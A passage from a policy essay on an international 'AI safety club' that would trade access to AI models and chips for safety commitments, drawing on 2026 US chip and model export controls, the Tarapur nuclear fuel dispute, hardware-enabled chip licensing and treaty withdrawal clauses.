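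Dennis and colleagues raise the general objection that benefit sharing may be redundant if AI spreads widely by itself. The problem is worse for a safety club, because members cannot trade access for inspections if the outsider can get nearly the same thing without giving anything in return.

India is the clearest case. It has been negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos, and advocates of a Trusted AI Corridor want a standing arrangement for such models. Being three or six months behind may matter little to an Indian hospital or tax office, but it matters much more to the people who defend banks and power stations, because an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that their own tools miss. The club's best offer to India is therefore early access for defenders and the chips to run the models. The chips matter because Kimi K3, for example, had 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable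 numbers in a model), and most companies would struggle to run anything that large on their own computers.

Moonshot, by contrast, has a model but needs customers. In August it was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, under which their cloud services would offer Kimi K3 and Moonshot would take up to 30% of the revenue. A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he was considering sanctions against the company. Access to markets may give the United States some leverage over Chinese developers that access to models does not. The talks also show how a club's own companies can weaken it, because American cloud companies stood to earn money from a firm their government was threatening with sanctions.

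### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026 the United States moved to prevent this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) applies to advanced chips sent anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the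 precision of its calculations. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip, they would take about 380 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for research and for smaller models.

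Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American-owned buyers that meet certain conditions. Singapore is covered even though it joined an American-led group on the day BIS announced the rule, by signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

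Early reports suggest the rule could slow Chinese AI development. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the new rules, together with measures OpenAI and Anthropic had taken against distillation, had delayed GLM-5.5, a model from another Chinese company, Z.AI.

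A longer interval between releases would increase a developer's average lag, even if each new model were no further behind on release day. Suppose Moonshot is two months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. In the invented example, the outsider refused the club's terms at a lag of five months and accepted them at eight.

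That calculation assumes that each new model still gets within two months of the leaders, which would be harder with less computing power. But China could also do better than the calculation suggests, because it leaves out other Chinese developers, who might release something better in the meantime. The reports appeared only a week after the rule took effect, so they mostly describe what companies expect. China will put more effort into its own chips, so the rule may have its greatest effect in the next year or two and a smaller one later.

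China's reported dependence on foreign data centres is currently the best evidence that withholding chips gives the United States leverage over it. The best evidence against this is that China is still only a short time behind after four years of restrictions. Both can be true if chips got through despite the restrictions, and model releases during 2027 should show whether the dependence or the short lag matters more.

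### Eighteen days in June

The US government has also tried withholding models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either of its newest models, Fable and Mythos. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that it applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

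Late that evening, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, including Americans (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). It did this to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so its reasons are known mainly from Anthropic's account. According to a summary of that account by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials were worried about a possible way round the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, including finding software flaws. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written evidence.

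The Commerce Department then relaxed the order by authorising release to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after the episode began, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

The order was extremely effective at cutting off access. A company can disable a hosted model within hours, while a ban on chip exports leaves every chip already sold in use. But the order gave almost no leverage over a rival. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China even in January 2025, and neither OpenAI nor Google offered its chatbot there, so Chinese companies had little lawful access to lose. American and allied customers lost access instead.

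Allied governments such as Canada and France responded by looking for ways to depend less on Washington. India settled for a spoken assurance of continued access and kept negotiating for Mythos into July, so the order had not deterred it from seeking American models.

Indian defence firms had already begun to protect themselves against delays in chip licensing by writing AI software that could run on older or domestic chips, so that they would not depend on Nvidia. Just Security reported before the order that approvals which used to take weeks were taking months, and that the licensing bureau had lost a fifth of its staff in a year. Such software would make India harder to pressure, but it could also leave Indian and American military drones unable to work together.

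None of these governments offered a safety commitment to get Fable back, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Washington asked for one, so the order doesn't show whether allies would accept safety rules in exchange for access. The allies did notice when they lost access, and some started planning for the next cutoff.

### Turning a restriction into an offer

The November rule has the same gap. BIS describes it as a barrier against circumvention and mentions no safety commitment that would earn a Chinese developer a licence. Even if Moonshot tested every model and reported every incident, the rule would still apply to it because it is based in China. Nobody is yet using whatever leverage the rule creates to obtain safety commitments.

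Data centres in countries such as Malaysia can apply before the February deadline for licences to keep their Chinese customers. Through this process, BIS could approve a fixed amount of computing for developers that test their models before release, report serious incidents and let the data centre's operator check what kind of work they are running. It could start with a small amount and increase it if the reports proved reliable. The United States would learn more about Chinese training runs this way than if the same work moved to Chinese chips in China.

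Many American officials would reasonably object that the computing power would strengthen a rival, and that the developer could do its most dangerous work at home and rent chips for the rest. The offer would also have to compete with smuggled chips, which come with no conditions. A small quota might still secure incident reports and tests, which would be a small burden on a developer, but it would be unlikely to secure inspections inside China.

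India would be a better first candidate for conditional access, because it has the most to gain and does little frontier work that it would have to restrain. But India's agreement would do little to reduce the danger from a Chinese laboratory. Members have less to offer China and would need to ask much more of it.

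## Would the terms hold after access was granted?

Exchanging access for safety commitments takes years. Club members may fear that the outsider will take the chips and drop its promises, while the outsider may fear that members will change the rules once it depends on them. Both problems arose between India and the United States long before 2008, in a dispute over fuel for one power station.

### Fuel for Tarapur

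In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station until 1993. American nuclear agreements normally set the terms of trade without guaranteeing any fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

Four years after India's 1974 nuclear test, the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Countries that the NPT did not recognise as nuclear-weapon states now had to accept comprehensive safeguards before they could buy American nuclear fuel. According to ThePrint, the act gave Washington two years to persuade India to accept them, but India refused.

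President Jimmy Carter wanted to keep supplying Tarapur anyway. In June 1980, after the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had declined to license two shipments, he authorised almost 40 tonnes of fuel by executive order. Carter (1980) warned in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* that if the United States refused, India could claim that Washington had broken the agreement. India might then consider itself free to reprocess the American fuel it already had, which would give it plutonium.

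Congress could stop the sale only if both houses voted against it. The House voted against it by 298 to 98, but the Senate let it through by 48 to 46, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Only one of the two shipments reached India.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament in October 1982 that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. American officials had replied that Congress would not accept this. He also said that Washington had proposed in July that France supply the fuel for Tarapur on the 1963 terms (the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982)). France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993, which India rejected. French fuel still arrived the following year, and France kept supplying it until the arrangement ended in October 1993 (Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993)). Russia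 later shipped fuel to Tarapur too, and the US State Department accused it of violating its commitments to the other nuclear suppliers, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Each side thought the other had cheated. An Indian editorial, the Girilal Jain Archive's *Breach of an agreement*, conceded that Washington had not formally broken the deal but argued that the new law had "in effect abrogated" it. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* accused India of a breach and urged Washington to act before 1993, after which there would be no deliveries left to suspend. India held that plutonium from the later fuel would be free of all restrictions once it left the plant.

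The United States damaged its reputation as a supplier without getting the wider safeguards it wanted, and other countries kept the reactors supplied. The dispute also helps explain why India pressed so hard for fuel assurances in 2006.

### What would follow another Indian test

The American and Indian governments knew this history when they negotiated the nuclear deal, but they never agreed in writing on what would happen if India tested a weapon, the most obvious way the deal could end. American law, the 123 agreement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision each treat a test differently.

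| | American law | 123 agreement | NSG decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name a test? | Yes | No | Only through a paragraph in the group's general guidelines |
| First step | The president determines that India has tested | One government gives written notice, with reasons, and the two consult | Any member can call a meeting |
| When trade stops | At once, unless the president waives the ban and Congress lets the waiver stand | After a year, or earlier if the government giving notice decides that talks have failed | When all members agree to stop it |
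| Goods already delivered | The United States must have a right to their return | Either side can demand them back, but must pay market value and removal costs | No provision for return |

The negotiators of each text had to satisfy different people. The U.S. Congress wanted the trade to end if India conducted a nuclear test, and in the Hyde Act it also committed the United States to seek a halt to other countries' sales. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had to convince India's parliament that the country could still test. The 123 agreement therefore leaves out the word "test" (U.S. Department of State, *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement*, 2007). Under it, both governments are to consider whether the events that led to a termination arose from "a changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states, such as a Pakistani test. The NSG needed consensus, so its members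 settled for a procedure.

The differences let each government describe the deal to its own public as it preferred. Singh told parliament in August 2007 that the 123 agreement reflected America's fuel assurances "in full" (quoted in Chellaney, 2008, *Bush administration’s answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal*). Five months later, according to the press report *In Secret Letter, Tough*, the State Department told Congress in a confidential letter that the assurances were not legally binding and that the United States could end cooperation immediately. The Arms Control Association noted that Indian officials had understood they would get a year's "cooling off" period.

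Varadarajan (2008) called the American position a unilateral repudiation, because the agreement covers fuel disruptions whatever their cause. One clause supports him, saying that the rules on ending cooperation are not meant to reduce India's rights under the fuel assurances. But the assurances are mostly statements of what the United States is "willing" or "prepared" to do, and the agreement provides no court or arbitrator, so the two governments would have to negotiate.

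India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so nobody knows which reading would prevail. If it tested again, American sales would probably stop, but India would lose little, since it has bought no American reactors under the deal. Russia agreed in 2009 to continue supplying fuel even if its own nuclear agreement with India ended, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia could also block a joint cut-off in the NSG. So India would probably keep much of its nuclear trade even if it broke its promise not to test, which was the suppliers' main concern.

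### The restriction of 2011

In June 2011 the suppliers agreed on new criteria for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. One requires the buyer to be an NPT member in good standing, which India could not satisfy. Indian officials saw the change as narrowing what the group had given them three years earlier.

The suppliers had left themselves room to do this. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), sales to India had to satisfy the rest of the guidelines "as revised", and sensitive exports stayed subject to two named paragraphs, which in 2008 mainly urged restraint. When members later tightened those paragraphs, the stricter terms also applied to India, and the waiver was not reopened.

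India lost little in practice, because several members had already said they did not intend to sell it this technology, and the United States could not have done so without amending the 123 agreement. Still, an outsider negotiating with an AI safety club would be wise to check the terms for words like "as revised".

The suppliers also got less than they might have expected. In September 2008 India had promised to adopt an Additional Protocol, but nobody had seen the text. The version the IAEA's board approved the following March requires India only to give information about its nuclear exports, according to the Congressional Research Service, and leaves out most of the standard provisions. India had also written to Washington that it intended to buy American reactors with a capacity of at least 10,000 megawatts. Fifteen years later, Tellis was still urging India to buy them.

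Neither the Indian protocol nor the 2011 rule clearly broke a binding obligation. Both governments used freedom the texts had left them, which is harder to prevent than cheating.

### What members could take back

How much the club and the outsider would have to fear from each other depends on which benefits the club provides.

| Benefit | How members could withdraw it | What the outsider would keep |
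|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through an interface | Close the account, within hours | Saved answers, and software it wrote with the model |
| Rented computing power | End the contract | Any model it has finished training and copied out |
| Delivered chips | Refuse repairs, updates and newer chips | Working chips for years |
| Model weights | They could not | A permanent copy |
| Research and testing methods | They could not | The knowledge |

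Outsiders can rely least on the benefits that members can easily withdraw. A hospital system that runs on a foreign company's interface could stop working overnight because of an unrelated dispute. An outsider will therefore prefer chips or model weights, which are harder to take back, and members will hesitate to hand them over for the same reason.

Chips also differ from reactor fuel, which gets used up. India had to keep buying fuel, so cutting off the supply still had some effect years after the first delivery. Chips keep working without further deliveries, so members' leverage comes from access to the next generation, and it lasts only while the members' chips are better than the outsider's own.

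The outsider cannot take back the information it has given inspectors either. It can send them home, but they will still know how many chips it has, where the chips are and how well it protects them. The club would keep this knowledge even if it then stopped delivering chips, so a government worried about this might ask for the first chips before the first inspection.

Delivering in stages limits what each side can lose. Suppose the club offers chips worth $15 billion, and the outsider's safety promises cost it $2 billion a year. If all the chips arrive at once, the outsider can stop complying the next day, save $2 billion a year and lose nothing. If the chips arrive in five annual batches worth $3 billion each, an outsider that stopped complying a year before the last batch would lose $3 billion to save $2 billion, and stopping earlier would lose it more. It therefore has reason to comply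 until the last batch. After that, members need something new to offer, such as newer chips.

To the outsider, though, annual batches look a lot like Tarapur, because members could add a condition every year. The agreement should therefore fix the conditions for all five batches at the start and list the breaches that allow members to withhold a batch. Even then, batches would not deter an outsider that expected its secret project to be worth far more than $3 billion.

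### Chips that enforce their own conditions

Engineers might be able to make chips easier to control after delivery. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip, that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. The chip could require an operating licence, and if the licence lapsed, the chip would stop working or accept only certain tasks. A club could renew the licences for as long as the outsider complied.

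The buyer would have to trust a device that its rivals could use against it. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism to restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. They also doubt that today's commercial security designs would be good enough, because chip companies rush products to market and customers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. Even an openly published design might contain a subtle backdoor, as people have suspected of two American encryption standards.

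They suggest several ways to build trust:

- Rival governments could design the device together and justify every choice to each other.
- Each bloc could supply its own version of the processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed.
- Each bloc could make the sealed enclosure for the other's chips, since it has every reason to make one that the other cannot open.
- Representatives of each bloc could watch production, and a separate organisation could test the finished processors.

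Using two processors would prevent either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but if the device locks whenever the processors disagree, either bloc could disable the chips by making its own processor fail. A buyer worried about sudden cut-offs would want the lock to allow ordinary civilian work to continue.

Testing a sample of finished devices would catch large-scale tampering more reliably than small-scale tampering. If inspectors examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the same test would have only a 0.1% chance of finding that device. Hardware guarantees are therefore more promising for stopping a large forbidden training run than for protecting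 model weights.

They would also not affect chips already in use. A club founded soon would have to rely on contracts and staged deliveries for its first years.

### How other treaties let states leave

An outsider will also want to know how it can get out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, examines how an agreement that capped the computing power used in training might end. Finke compares the exit terms of earlier treaties, including these:

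| Treaty | Duration | Notice to withdraw | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | Two years, with no reason needed | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, since made permanent | Three months, citing extraordinary events | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but many states do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
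| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but members accuse each other of violations |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months, citing extraordinary events | Later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | No end date | One year, after an initial three | The United States has used the clause |
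| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months, and not during an armed conflict | Nobody has left |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.

None of the treaties Finke surveyed defines what would count as success and make the treaty unnecessary. They mainly deal with states that want to leave early. An AI agreement needs to cover both early withdrawal and its own success, because a limit that makes sense while researchers cannot control advanced systems might be pointless once they can.

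Finke recommends a first term of five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the deal for two years or let it expire. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

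The four months are based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build, and notes that the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months. Parties should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country. Without such an outsider, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

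This reasoning suits an agreement that only imposes limits. If the agreement also supplies chips, a state that has decided to leave could keep collecting them during its notice period. At 10,000 chips a month, it would receive another 40,000, enough to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a week at the chip speed assumed earlier. Deliveries should therefore stop on the day a state gives notice, while inspections should continue until it has left.

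A fixed term has a similar weakness. Finke points out that developers who expect the limit to end will prepare for that date, and might be ready to start very large training runs as soon as it passes. The end date also gives companies an obvious time to lobby governments against renewal.

### Who has to act to stop the trade

The Tarapur vote of 1980 shows how much depends on the default outcome when politicians disagree. Three quarters of the House members who voted opposed the fuel shipments, but the sale went ahead because the law required both chambers to object. The NSG's decision on India works similarly, in that trade continues until every member agrees to stop it. Under Section 129 of the US Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, a nuclear test ends exports unless the president acts to continue them.

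An AI safety club could copy the American approach by automatically suspending new deliveries after certain breaches, until members voted to resume them. The breaches would have to be easy to establish, such as a refused inspection or a missed deadline for declaring chips. Governments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but they might argue for months about whether a training run broke a limit. The outsider could have 30 days to correct a mistake, and existing services could continue during a suspension so that a late form did not disrupt hospitals.

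Suspension becomes harder if the club admits the outsider as a full member and decides by consensus, because the new member could veto its own suspension. It could also block stricter rules when AI became more dangerous. India has no veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group because China has kept it out, although a friendly member could use its own veto on India's behalf.

The simplest remedy is to deny a member any vote on its own breach and let a large majority decide. Finke similarly suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties could be enough to move an agreement into its next phase. But a newcomer outnumbered by its rivals' allies would see majority rule as a way for them to rewrite its obligations, and China would almost certainly refuse it in a Western-led club.

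A club could let a majority suspend a member for a listed breach, but not add to a member's obligations without its consent. To stop a member from using that protection to preserve outdated limits, the whole arrangement could expire every three years unless all sides renewed it. A member that blocked a necessary revision would lose its access at the end of the term. The others would lose their inspections on the same day, so they would have reason to keep their demands moderate.
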